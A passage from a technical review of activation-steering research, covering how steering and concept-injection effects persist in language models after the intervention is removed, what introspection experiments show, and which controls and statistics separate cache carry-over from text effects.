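This could explain why the effect depends on continued driving. The product never appeared before the eighth token, so if the drive ends early, the text may contain no multiplication to continue. The plus sign in the prompt also remains in the context and favours addition. A Chinese answer, by contrast, adds evidence of Chinese with every character. In the toy calculation, *a* would be large for arithmetic and small for language. Liu's tests are consistent with this explanation but do not establish it.

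For the language neuron, Liu also measured how the model's response to the drive changed as the answer got longer. The response, measured as the curvature of the model's preference for Chinese, rose by up to about 36% when the drive was on throughout, but stayed flat when Liu fed the model a fixed opening processed without the drive. Liu attributes the rise to feedback from the text the model had written. But the two conditions differed in both the text and the cache, so the comparison can't show which caused the rise.

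### What twelve prompts can support

The difference between 11 and 0 is unlikely to be due to chance. If the two openings were equally likely to lead to Chinese, eleven differences in the same direction would occur about once in a thousand times. The 95% interval for the rate of Chinese continuations is 65% to 98% with the forced opening and 0% to 24% with the baseline opening. For this model and this kind of prompt, a Chinese opening is usually enough to make the model continue in Chinese.

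The cache's effect is much less certain. The highest release rate, 12 of 12, is 8 percentage points above the forced-opening rate. Treating the two rates as separate samples gives a 95% interval for the difference of about −17 to +35 points, so the steered cache might add nothing or as much as a third of the total effect.

Running more prompts would narrow this interval, but the text alone already produces Chinese 92% of the time, so the cache can raise that rate by at most 8 percentage points. An experimenter could use a shorter or more ambiguous opening that the unsteered model continues in Chinese about half the time, and test whether the steered cache changes that rate. The probability of a Chinese next token would be a more sensitive measure than a count of Chinese answers.

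Generalising to other behaviours is riskier. Nearly every character of a Chinese answer shows its language, while a polite answer may contain only a few polite words. Of the two behaviours Liu released, arithmetic did not sustain itself.

### Prefix Steering

Zhu and Zhu tested a wider range of behaviours with a method they call Prefix Steering. It adds a vector with coefficient

cₜ = c₀ for 0 ≤ t < k

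cₜ = 0 for t ≥ k

where t = 0 is the last token of the prompt and k is the number of steered positions. With k = 1, the hook acts only on the last prompt token. The model's pass over that token chooses the first word of the answer, so the intervention changes one choice directly and leaves altered cache entries at one position. With k = 5, the hook also covers the first four tokens the model writes.

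They tried one-token, five-token and continuous steering on Qwen3 1.7B and 14B and on OLMo 3 7B and 32B. Three of the five tasks were to refuse harmful requests, express positive sentiment and write politely. The other two required a particular format for the final answer to a maths problem. Besides adding the steering vector to the activation, they used COAST, which rotates the activation to a chosen angle with the steering direction without changing the activation's length.

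Zhu and Zhu plot the scores for each steering duration but don't tabulate them, so exact retention ratios are unavailable. Steering only the first one or five tokens often kept much of the control that continuous steering gave, and usually reduced the model's accuracy on other questions less. On OLMo 3 7B, steering five tokens generally gave stronger control than steering one, but lowered accuracy somewhat. In a test of more durations on that model, steering beyond a short prefix increased control modestly and lowered accuracy more. Continuous steering still gave the strongest control in some settings.

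In one illustrative example, steering the last prompt token of a harmful request makes the model begin with "Sorry" and go on to refuse. The text already generated could easily account for the continued refusal.

They also compared short prefixes with schedules that weaken the steering gradually. One of these, an adaptive rule by Scalena and colleagues, compares the next-token probabilities with and without steering at each step and sets the strength according to how much they differ, up to a maximum. Zhu and Zhu note that the rule steers most strongly early in the answer. Carry-over would produce this pattern, because steering has less left to change once the answer has started in the desired manner. But the rule can't show whether the text or the cache is responsible.

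### Formatting an answer after the reasoning

The formatting tasks are more informative about persistence because the behaviour appears long after the steering has ended. Zhu and Zhu split 500 maths problems into 50 for building the vector, 50 for choosing the layer and strength, and 400 for evaluation. The vector was the mean difference in activations at the last prompt token between problems with and without a format instruction. Answers could be up to 4,096 tokens long, and another language model judged only whether the last line had the required form.

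One task required the final answer in a box, and the other required it in plain text. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models already tend to box mathematical answers, so plain text is the harder test. Prompting worked well for the boxed format but less well for plain text, where steering gave stronger control.

It is less obvious here than in the refusal example that the effect persists through the text, because a page of algebra may contain no hint of the last line's format. The model might mention the format early on and follow that remark later. Or it might attend to the altered entry at the last prompt token when it writes the last line, much as it would attend to an instruction.

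Zhu and Zhu give a mathematical reason to take the second possibility seriously. Suppose an attention head gives the last prompt token a weight aₜ and would give an added instruction token a weight aₚ, before the weights are scaled to sum to one. Steering can reproduce the instruction's effect on that head by changing the weight and value of the existing token to

a′ = aₜ + aₚ

v′ = (aₜvₜ + aₚvₚ) / (aₜ + aₚ)

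The steered token then makes the same contribution to the head's output as the two tokens would together. For example, if the instruction would have had three times the original token's weight, the steered token has four times that weight, and three-quarters of its value comes from the instruction. This construction works if some direction changes the token's attention score without changing its value.

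This proof covers a single attention head and holds the rest of the model's state fixed. The behavioural experiments also used different vectors from the constructed ones, although the two pointed in partly similar directions in OLMo 3 7B. The result therefore shows that a cached entry could act like an instruction, but not that this is how the formatting effect lasted.

### Strength in place of duration

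A brief intervention can still be large. Zhu and Zhu set the strength of additive steering as a multiple of the average length of an activation vector. At their highest setting, the added vector is ten times that length, so it practically replaces the original activation.

As noted earlier, they chose the strength separately for each duration. Their own analysis shows why this matters. Steering with strength λ at many positions has a similar effect on an attention head to steering at one position j with strength

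β = λ · Σ aᵢ / aⱼ

where the sum covers all the steered positions. If a head attends equally to 128 positions steered at strength 0.1, the matching one-token strength is 12.8. On 100 examples in OLMo 3 7B, the strength predicted by this formula gave the smallest average difference in attention output among those they tried.

Good results from one-token steering may therefore be partly due to a stronger intervention. Zhu and Zhu partly checked this for the safety task on OLMo 3 7B by varying the strength when steering one token, five tokens and the whole answer. Steering only the first one or five tokens balanced safety and accuracy better, while stronger steering of the whole answer added little safety and substantially reduced accuracy. This supports the practical claim that steering every token is often unnecessary.

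The scoring also limits the safety, sentiment and politeness tasks, because the judge read the whole answer, including the opening words generated under steering. A warm first sentence could earn a mark for politeness even if the rest of the answer were neutral. The formatting tasks avoid this problem because only the last line counts.

None of the experiments separates the effect of the cache from that of the text. The plain-format task would be a good one for testing this. An experimenter could stop a steered run just before its final line, re-encode the prompt and reasoning without the hook, and let the model finish. A plain-text answer would mean that the reasoning text was enough to maintain the format, while a boxed answer would mean that the plain format had depended on the cache.

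One-token steering would also make the cache-only condition easier to interpret. The hook acts on the last prompt token, whose activation doesn't depend on later text. The experimenter could apply the same change and then teacher-force the baseline run's reasoning, again stopping before the final line. The altered cache entries at the last prompt token would be identical to those in the original steered run, so a plain-text answer after this reasoning would be direct evidence that the cache had carried the format.

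## Asking a model about an intervention that has ended

Researchers can also measure what remains of an intervention by asking the model about it. They inject a concept, such as bread, while the model processes one passage, then stop the injection and later ask whether the model detects an injected thought. If the model is more likely to answer "yes" than in a baseline run, the injection has had a lasting effect. But the injection could change the model's answer even if the model can't detect anything about its own state.

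### Where the method comes from

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) introduced the method, called concept injection, and tested it on Anthropic's Claude models. Each steering vector was the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about" a given word, minus the average for 100 other words. In the main test, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" and would do so on half the trials, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection and named the concept on about 20% of trials. Lindsey saw no false reports from the production models in 100 trials without an injection.

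That test does not measure persistence, because the injection began just before the question and continued through the whole answer. In two other tests, Lindsey injected the vector only on the tokens of an unrelated sentence. In one of them, Lindsey asked the model either to name the word it thought about when reading the sentence or to repeat the sentence. All the models did substantially better than chance at both naming the injected word and repeating the sentence.

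The other test left a longer gap between the injection and the question. Lindsey forced the model's reply to be a random word, such as "bread", and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident, but did so less often if Lindsey had injected the vector for that word on the sentence before the forced reply. Injecting it on the later question instead did not have a similar effect. Since the text was the same with and without the earlier injection, the difference must have come through the cache.

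### Inject, remove, ask

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) designed their experiment around removing the intervention. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model with 64 layers, and nine concepts: cats, bread, love, fear, death, truth, creativity, programming and music. For each concept, they compared activations for prompts that asked the model to talk about that concept with activations for prompts that asked it to talk about anything, and found the main direction separating the two.

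They added the vector in layers 21 to 42 while the model processed a first user message and a fixed reply. They then detached the hook and added a second message asking whether the model detected an injected thought in its previous message. They started the model's answer with "The answer is" and recorded the probability that the next token was "yes".

The model wrote none of this text. If it had written its own reply under the cats vector, it might have mentioned cats, and it could then have inferred the injection from the transcript, as any other reader could. Because the text is fixed, the transcript is identical in the injected and baseline runs. The statement in the first message that a concept has been injected also appears in the baseline runs, so it can't explain a difference between them. Any difference in the next-token probability must therefore be due to cache carry-over from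 the first turn.

### How much the prompt matters

When the model was given only a correct description of the injection, its probability of answering "yes" was 0.2% in the baseline run and 0.3% after an injection. Detecting such a small difference by sampling would take roughly 20,000 answers per condition.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then added a document explaining how the cache makes earlier activations available to later tokens, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" after an injection rose to 39.9%, while the baseline rose only to 0.8%. These are probabilities averaged across nine concepts and ten versions of each vector, not the share of cases in which "yes" was the model's most probable answer.

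By these averages, the injection multiplied the odds of "yes" by about 1.5 without the document and by about 80 with it. The document therefore increased the injection's effect on the answer as well as the model's general tendency to say "yes".

The full experiment combined four descriptions of the intervention with six choices of background text, making 24 conditions. One description was correct, one wrongly said that the researcher had fine-tuned the model's weights, one was vague and one was poetic. The background was either nothing, the explanatory document, meaningless filler, a poetic text, an article about gardening or a history of introspection in human psychology. To compare conditions, they used

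accuracy = ½ [P(yes | injection) + P(no | no injection)]

where guessing gives 50%. With the correct description, accuracy ranged from 42% to 70%. The explanatory document gave the highest figure, while the poetic text raised the baseline probability of "yes" to 47%, and injection then lowered it. The vague description did better, at 68% to 84%, and its best result came with the meaningless filler.

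However, the vague version asked whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" at that moment. As Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge, the model could answer yes simply because the injected concept was still influencing it. The higher accuracy therefore isn't better evidence that the model detects an intervention.

### Which concept remains

To test whether anything specific to the concept remained, they gave the model a numbered list of the nine concepts and a "no injection" option, again with the hook off, and recorded the probability of each digit. They shuffled the list between repetitions, so a leftover tendency to write "love" would not produce the right number. After dropping the "no injection" option, they calculated the mutual information between the injected concept i and the chosen concept j:

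I = Σ P(i, j) log₂ [P(i, j) / (P(i) · P(j))]

Here P(i, j) is the probability that concept i is injected and the model chooses concept j, and P(i) and P(j) are the overall probabilities of injecting i and choosing j. Mutual information measures how much the choice reduces an observer's uncertainty about the injection. It is zero if the choice and the injection are unrelated. With nine equally likely concepts, its maximum is log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. A model that could only narrow the concept down to the right group of three, and then guessed within that group, would score log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits.

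The highest of the 24 results, 1.66 bits, came from combining the poetic description with the history of introspection. With the correct description, the explanatory document raised the score from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. No condition scored below 0.52 bits.

The results varied widely between concepts. These are five of the nine in the 1.05-bit condition:

| Concept | Chosen when injected | Chosen on average across all injections |
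|---|---|---|
| Programming | 99.7% | 43.0% |
| Truth | 95.6% | 32.1% |
| Love | 38.9% | 4.8% |
| Death | 5.9% | 10.7% |
| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Averaged over all nine concepts, the model chose correctly about 30% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. It chose programming or truth 75% of the time, so their high scores partly reflect a tendency to choose them whichever concept was injected. The result for love is more convincing in one respect, because the model chose it eight times as often when it was injected as it did on average.

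Mutual information also doesn't depend on whether the model chooses correctly. If the model always chose "fear" after an injection of love and "love" after an injection of fear, an observer could still work out which concept had been injected, and the score would be no lower. The score measures how much an observer could learn from the model's choices, which may be more than the model can report correctly.

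### Signals before the output

The concept scores above come from layer 62, before the model's final output. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues obtained them with the logit lens, which converts an intermediate residual vector into token scores as if it had come from the last layer:

zₗ = W · norm(hₗ)

Here hₗ is the residual vector after layer l, norm is the model's final normalisation, and W is the matrix that turns the last layer's vector into a score for every token.

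For the yes-or-no question, the injected and baseline runs began to differ around layer 48, although the injection had covered only layers 21 to 42. The gap was widest at layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100%. The gap then shrank sharply in the last two or three layers. Mutual information also peaked at layers 61 and 62 and then fell.

The output can therefore understate how much of an effect remains inside the model. But a high probability of "yes" at layer 60 doesn't necessarily mean the model reached that answer and then suppressed it, because the remaining layers help determine the answer.

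Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the late drop. Later training may discourage unusual claims, such claims may be rare in the original training text, or the model may answer no to unfamiliar questions by default. They tested none of these but cite evidence for the first from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). In that study, deleting directions associated with refusal in Gemma 3 27B raised the detection rate for injections from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false positive rate from 0% to 7.3%.

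### Is it only a tendency to say yes?

An injection might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey tested this with 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer was no and found no increase in "yes" answers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used 34 control questions of four kinds. The table gives the largest changes they reported with the correct description of the injection.

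| Question | Example | Largest change in P(yes), percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Factual, answer no (16) | Can humans breathe underwater without equipment? | Under 0.2 |
| Factual, answer yes (8) | Is the Earth a planet? | Under 0.2 |
| Ambiguous (6) | Is a calzone a pizza? | 8.0 |
| Confusing (4) | Do snakes have eyelids? | 25.8 |
| About the injection | Do you detect an injected thought? | 39.1 |

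The factual questions are weaker controls than they seem because their probabilities start so close to 0% or 100%. Multiplying the odds by 80, as the injection did for the main question, would raise a probability of 0.001% to only 0.08%. The ambiguous questions are a better test, since the same multiplication would raise a probability of 50% to almost 99%. Their probabilities moved by at most 8 points, so the injection did not raise the odds of a yes by the same factor for every question.

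The correct answer to the confusing questions is no, but models often get them wrong. In several conditions, though not with the explanatory document, injection shifted the answers to these questions more than the answer to the question about the injection. Injection may therefore disturb answers the model is already uncertain about, possibly including its answer about the injection.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also replaced each concept vector with a random direction of the same length. Across 16 of the prompt conditions, random directions raised the probability of "yes" by 0.24 points on average, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors. In one condition, random directions raised it by 10.9 points, but concept vectors raised it by 45.1. The size of the disturbance alone therefore doesn't explain the result.

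Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used controls closer to the injection question. They told Qwen3-235B that a researcher might give it the sensation of having hands, or that Donald Trump might be injecting thoughts into a cow's mind, each on half the trials. With a concept vector added at layer 30 at the highest strength, the model reported feeling hands 29% of the time and agreed with the claim about the cow in 16.3% of coherent answers. It reported injected thoughts more often than either at the same layer. But at many other layers, it was as likely to report an injection in another model, whose conversation it had only read, as in itself.

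The steering stayed on during these controls, so they do not show how much of this bias remains once the steering is removed. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not ask about comparable but impossible manipulations, so some of their 39.1-point increase could come from the same bias.

Control questions kept Pearson-Vogel and colleagues from misreading another experiment. They built the cache for the first turn with a copy of the model that fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned, then had the original model answer the question. The probability of "yes" rose by 0.8 points on the injection question but by 11.9 points on the ambiguous control questions. A steering vector imitating the fine-tuned model gave increases of 2.0 and 16.6 points. They did not count either result as detection.

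### Two larger models

They repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with three versions of each vector instead of ten. Both models showed an effect, but the explanatory document strengthened it in one and weakened it in the other. The accuracies below are for the correct description of the injection. The last column gives the highest mutual information in any condition.

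| Model | Accuracy, no document | Accuracy, explanatory document | Highest mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% | 1.66 bits |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% | 1.19 bits |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% | 0.92 bits |

With the document, Llama gave "yes" a probability of 97% even without an injection. Its accuracy of 37.9% implies that an injection lowered this to about 73%. The cache still affected the answer, but it lowered the probability of "yes" when it should have raised it. The larger Qwen model did well with almost any background text, so the explanation of the cache did not especially help.

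These results support persistence in all three models, but accuracy in any one condition is a poor measure of how much persists. An experimenter who tested Llama only with the document, or the smaller Qwen only without it, could wrongly conclude that little or nothing remained.

### Detecting something without identifying it

Lederman and Mahowald argue that detection is "content-agnostic", meaning that a model can detect that something is unusual without access to what it is. They injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of usable answers but named the right concept in only 1.3% to 13.9%. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple". If Qwen had partial access to the injected concept, its wrong guesses should have tended to resemble it.

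In most of Lederman and Mahowald's experiments, the injection continued while the model answered. In one experiment on Qwen, they stopped it at the last token of the user's turn, which allows a direct comparison with continuous injection. Detection rates were almost the same. At layer 80, the rate was 3.6% when the injection stopped and 2.4% when it continued. But for injections at layers 50 to 90, the model mentioned the injected concept much less often once the injection had stopped. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that whether the model reports a detection is determined early, and that continued injection then supplies the concept's name.

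Their results for earlier layers fit this account less well. When the concept was injected at layers 20 to 40, stopping the steering did not significantly change how often the model mentioned it. That range includes layer 30, where detection was highest, and most of the layers at which reports about the model itself clearly exceeded reports about another model. The model therefore did not need continued steering to name the concept in the cases where detection was most convincing.

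The cache may explain the difference between layers, since an injection at a later layer alters fewer entries and may leave less information about the concept. Timing could also contribute, because the model often outputs "yes" at the start of its answer and the correct concept name only later. In a separate experiment with continuous steering, correct names appeared after about 15 to 43 words on average, depending on the layer. A fading trace of the injection could therefore affect the first word but be too weak to affect the name.

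The list experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues shows that information about the concept can outlast the injection. But choosing from nine options is easier than naming a concept unprompted, and Lederman and Mahowald point out that the remaining information may not cause the model's "yes". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this. In their results, yes-or-no detection was at chance for the prompt with the highest mutual information, 1.66 bits.

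Across the 24 prompts, they did find a correlation of 0.68 between mutual information and the probability of "yes" after an injection, which they interpret as possible evidence of a shared ability. This probability isn't corrected for false positives, so prompts that make the model say "yes" whether or not there was an injection could contribute to the correlation. In the two larger models, the correlations were only 0.19 and 0.23, and neither was statistically significant.

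### What the answers reveal about self-knowledge

There is strong evidence that information about an injection remains after the injection is removed. The text is identical in the injected and baseline runs, and the concept scores are above zero in every condition for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. There is also good evidence that models can use some of this information, since it changes their answers about injections and, in Lindsey's test, about whether they meant a forced reply. But this depends heavily on the model and the prompt. The evidence does not establish that a model represents that something has altered its activations.

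Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) explain in *Can LLMs Introspect?* why accurate reports would not be enough to show that a model represents its own state. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever an activation vector exceeded a certain length. Its reports could be reliable without any such representation.

Singh and colleagues also tested whether models could distinguish an injection from an unusual prompt. In the "gaslight" condition, they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but did not change its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B could distinguish injections from ordinary runs to some extent, but they also reported injections in many gaslight runs. When the researchers offered prompt manipulation as a third answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that there had been no intervention. For these two models, the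 injection covered only the question at the end of the prompt, so it had already stopped when the models answered.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not run this test on their own model. They object that an unusual prompt also changes activations, so a model that confuses such a prompt with an injection might have access to its state but not to the cause. They do report related evidence from a prompt that misdescribed the intervention, saying that the researcher had fine-tuned the weights. When this prompt included the explanatory document, accuracy reached 84%. This figure counts "yes" after an injection as correct, so the probability of "yes" must have been at least about two-thirds in the runs with an injection. The model had not been fine-tuned, so every "yes" affirmed an intervention that had not happened.

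## Recovery that begins while the intervention is still on

By comparing an injected run with a baseline run, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues could show that the injection still had an effect after it was removed. To show that a model recovered because steering stopped, an experimenter also needs a continuous run, in which steering stays on throughout. The model may already have been correcting itself before steering stopped, or the effect may have been fading as the text grew longer. Either process can continue after removal, and without a continuous run the experimenter will attribute all of the recovery to the removal.

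Later layers can push back against a steering vector within a single pass, but the recoveries described here unfold over sentences or whole conversations.

### Restarts under steering

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models off topic and looked for answers in which the models returned to the question. The steering directions came from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a very large set. These directions are called features, and many correspond to a recognisable topic, such as cooking terms.

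McKenzie and colleagues asked the models 38 everyday questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet, and added an unrelated feature to the residual stream at every generated token. They set each feature's strength separately, aiming for first attempts that scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance.

In one example, Llama 3.3 70B was asked how to calculate probability while being steered towards human body positions. It wrote that the reader should stand with their feet together, lean forward and count the "zaps" they felt. After a similar passage about sitting, it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained how to count possible outcomes. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75, with the steering still on.

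A judge model split each answer wherever the tested model explicitly started over, then scored each attempt. Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers. Its last attempt beat its first in about half of those, or 3.8% of all answers. The rate was below 1% in Llama 3.1 8B and in three Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. None of the 7,892 unsteered answers contained a restart, so steering caused the restarts. Steering stayed on for every token, so its removal can't have caused them.

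The 3.8% figure depends heavily on the setup. Restarts were most common just below the calibrated strength, and stronger steering produced repetitive text. McKenzie and colleagues chose the steering layer partly because recovery was easier to see there. When they told the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, the restart rate rose from 7.4% to 31.7%.

They acknowledge that their judge counts only explicit restarts and misses answers that return to the question without comment. They tried a second judge that looked for gradual improvement, and had a person rate 40 of the same answers blind. Answers that the second judge scored at 8 or more out of 10 for recovery averaged only 3.3 from the person, so they did not use it for any quantitative claim. The full rate of recovery under steering is therefore unknown and could be well above 3.8%.

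### Features linked to the restarts

McKenzie and colleagues looked for an internal cause by comparing Llama's activations on answers paired with the right question and on answers paired with the wrong one. They found 26 features that differed. Deleting these features during steering lowered the restart rate by 25%, from 7.4% to 5.5%, and barely changed the quality of first attempts. Deleting random features with similar activity resulted in a rate of 7.9%, so the reduction was not a general effect of deleting features.

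The result was less certain on 20 new questions. McKenzie and colleagues report that deletion reduced successful restarts on these questions by 30–45%. But in their figures for all 26 features together, the restart rate fell from 5.0% to 3.8%, a reduction of 24%, or from about 12 answers to 9. Some features were more active on off-topic text and others on on-topic text, and deleting either kind alone reduced restarts. The features appear to contribute to restarting, but three-quarters of the restarts in the main test happened without them.

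### Two controls

The model may restart because it reads its own off-topic text, or because it somehow detects the steering itself. McKenzie and colleagues tested this by having an unsteered copy of the model continue the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered answers, so the text was re-encoded without steering.

The unsteered model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the opening, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. When steered on the same questions, the model restarted in only 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those restarts improved the answer. The off-topic text can therefore trigger a restart without any signal from the steering.

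The figures also suggest that removing the steering makes a restart more likely, by between 4 and 11.5 percentage points. However, the steered model wrote its answers from scratch instead of continuing the same openings, so the two conditions differ in more than the steering. It's also unclear whether the 86% or more of unsteered continuations without a restart stayed off topic, which would be text carry-over, or returned to the question silently.

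In the other control, McKenzie and colleagues examined what keeps the model on topic after a restart. They took 447 answers in which the model had restarted and improved, and scored text written under steering in three conditions.

| What the model wrote under steering | Mean relevance score |
|---|---|
| An answer with no opening supplied | 8.7 |
| A continuation of an on-topic opening written without steering | 30.4 |
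| The original text after the restart | 54.5 |

The on-topic opening was as long as the text after the restart but raised the score only about half as much. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that recent on-topic text explains roughly half of the improvement, and that the rest may come from the correction's specific wording or from some internal process.

Selection could account for some of the remaining half. An answer entered the sample only if its last attempt scored higher than its first, so the text after the restart had already been selected for scoring well. The continuations in the middle row were new and were not filtered this way. A fairer comparison would cut each answer just after the restart phrase and have the model write a new continuation with the steering still on. If the new text scored close to 54.5, the case for sustained resistance would be much stronger.

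### Twenty turns of steering

Effects can also fade without any visible correction. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) ran 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B, with 30 conversations per method. They steered the model towards five concepts, including islands and artistic criticism. A judge rated each reply from 0 to 2 for the concept and for fluency, and a reply passed if it scored at least 1 on both.

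Their description implies that the steering stayed on in every turn, though they don't state it outright. They define additive steering as adding the vector to each token during generation, call their own method a "static" intervention, and mention no point at which they switched it off. The percentages below are therefore best read as changes from the average of the first three turns to the average of the last three, with the steering on throughout.

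| Method | On-concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive activation addition | 51 → 50 | 65 → 13 | 36 → 10 |
| System prompt naming the concept | 91 → 71 | 100 → 100 | 91 → 71 |
| Contrastive covariance steering (their method) | 95 → 98 | 98 → 83 | 93 → 80 |
| No steering | 2 → 2 | 100 → 100 | 2 → 2 |

Both declines happened while the intervention was still on. Contrastive activation addition, the standard mean-difference method, fell from 36% to 10% because the text broke down into repetition, though the concept appeared in as many replies at the end as at the start. The system prompt fell from 91% to 71% because its effect faded, and the replies stayed fluent but lost the concept.

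Some of the change in a conversation can also happen without any intervention. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user push Qwen3-14B towards valuing security for ten turns, while a system prompt told the model to favour self-direction. The model's leaning towards self-direction, estimated from its activations, fell by 1.96 points between the first turn and the last. Without the system prompt, it fell by 1.18 points under the same pressure from the user, so about 60% of the decline would probably have happened without the prompt.

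The trend also depends on the method. In another of their tests, the user and the intervention both pushed Llama 3.1 8B towards valuing power over concern for others. The model drifted back by 1.15 points over the conversation when the intervention was a system prompt, but with contrastive activation addition it ended 0.13 points further towards power than it began. An experimenter therefore has to measure the trend in a continuous run of the same method on the same task, rather than subtract a standard rate of fading.

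### Subtracting the change that would have happened anyway

As before, k is the number of tokens since removal, and R(k), C(k) and B(k) are the outcomes in the released, continuous and baseline runs. The released run changes by R(k) − R(0) after removal. The continuous run estimates how much of that change would have happened with the hook still on, which is C(k) − C(0). Subtracting one from the other leaves the change caused by removal:

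D(k) = [R(k) − R(0)] − [C(k) − C(0)]

The cleanest way to get the two runs is to generate one steered run up to the removal point, copy its text and cache, and continue one copy with the hook on and the other with it off. Then R(0) = C(0), so D(k) = R(k) − C(k). If the experimenter generates the runs separately, their values at removal will differ by chance. The full formula corrects for this difference but also adds noise. If scores vary equally at both times, the correction makes the estimate more precise only when the correlation between an answer's score at removal and its later score is above 0.5.

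The baseline run is not needed to calculate D(k), but it shows how much of the total recovery the removal explains. The fall in the effect since removal splits into two parts:

[R(0) − B(0)] − [R(k) − B(k)] = {[C(0) − B(0)] − [C(k) − B(k)]} − D(k)

The part in braces is the fading that happens with the hook still on. The rest, −D(k), is the additional fading caused by removal.

In a constructed example, an experimenter steers a model off topic for 100 tokens and then removes the hook. Each run has 200 answers, and the outcome is the share whose latest sentence is off topic.

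| Run | At removal | 100 tokens later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Released | 0.80 | 0.45 | −0.35 |
| Continuous | 0.80 | 0.46 | −0.34 |

The released run lost 47% of the effect (0.35/0.75) within 100 tokens of removal, but the continuous run lost almost as much, so D is −0.35 + 0.34 = −0.01. With only the baseline and released runs, the experimenter could have attributed the whole loss to removal. If the two sets of continuations are independent, the 95% interval for D runs from about −0.11 to 0.09, so removal could still have had a modest effect in either direction.

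The comparison can also reveal a recovery that isn't visible in the released run alone. In *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026), the similarity between a model's activations and the steering vector rose with token position while the vector was on. If a continuous run rises like this and the released run stays flat, the effect looks fully persistent in the released run, but D is negative because removal stopped the rise.

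D still depends on which outcome is measured. Suppose an experimenter had stopped contrastive activation addition after the third turn of the 20-turn test, and the replies had returned to the unsteered rates by the end. The share of replies that were both fluent and on-concept would have fallen by 34 points, from 36% to 2%. Under continued steering it fell by 26 points, so D would be only −8. For the concept alone, the released run would have fallen by 49 points and the continuous run by 1, giving a D of −48. The combined score would make a complete loss of the concept look like a small effect of removal, because continued steering also left few replies that were both fluent and on-concept.

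### Why the removal time should be fixed in advance

An experimenter who removes the hook when the steering seems to be working best will usually see recovery, even if removal does nothing. Suppose each sentence written under steering has a 60% chance of being off topic, regardless of the sentence before it. If the experimenter always removes the hook right after an off-topic sentence, the off-topic rate will fall from 100% in that sentence to 60% in the next, just as it would have with the hook left on.

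Removing the steering only after the model shows a sign of recovery causes a similar error. If the experimenter had removed it just after Llama wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!", the explanation of probability that followed would have looked like a result of the removal.

Some steering methods have this problem by design because they adjust to the model's state. *DIAL* (2026) changes an activation only if it falls short of a learned threshold, and *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) describes other methods that track internal states to decide whether to steer. These methods tend to pause when the model is already behaving as intended. An experimenter who treated the pauses as removals would find strong persistence, but the intended behaviour began before the pause and may have caused it.

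A schedule that weakens the steering over time, like the one in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model Steering* (2025), avoids this if the experimenter sets it beforehand. However, there may be little steering left to remove late in the answer. The continuous run also has to keep following the schedule, because holding its strength constant after the removal point would make D include the effect of stronger steering.

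The simplest safeguard is to choose each removal time at random before generation starts, for example from 50, 100 and 200 tokens, and to copy the run at that point regardless of the text. Using several removal times also shows whether longer steering makes the effect more persistent. To study removal after a particular event, such as a spoken restart, the experimenter can fix the rule in advance and copy the run whenever the event occurs. The comparison between the two copies is still fair, but the result applies only to answers in which the event occurs.

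## Confounds, controls and statistics

Fixing the removal time in advance makes the comparison fair only if the removal works. Removal can fail without an error message, and the scoring and statistics can also produce false signs of persistence or recovery.

### Removal that fails

A hook can stay attached by accident, for example if an experimenter runs the attaching code twice but detaches only one hook. The hooks then add 2c·v before removal and c·v afterwards. If the effect is proportional to the strength, half of it remains for as long as the model writes, which looks like stable partial persistence. The lower-layer check described earlier detects the leftover hook, as does giving the saved text and cache to a freshly loaded copy of the model, which has no hooks.

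Changing activations in place causes subtler errors, because it overwrites the original values. If the experimenter has saved the baseline activation in a variable that points to the same memory, adding the steering vector changes the saved baseline too. The steered and baseline activations then look identical, and the experimenter may report full recovery.

Splitting a run into continuous and released branches can also create false persistence. If the branches share one cache instead of having separate copies, the continuous branch can write steered entries that the released branch then reads. Running the released branch both before and after the continuous one exposes this error, because its two results should match.

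An experimenter might also steer by adding the vector to a layer's stored bias and subtracting it afterwards. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, values between 8 and 16 are spaced 0.0625 apart. Adding 8 to a bias of 0.01 therefore gives 8, and subtracting 8 leaves 0 instead of 0.01. This permanently changes the model, and any resulting difference will look like a persistent effect of the steering. Restoring the bias from a saved copy avoids this.

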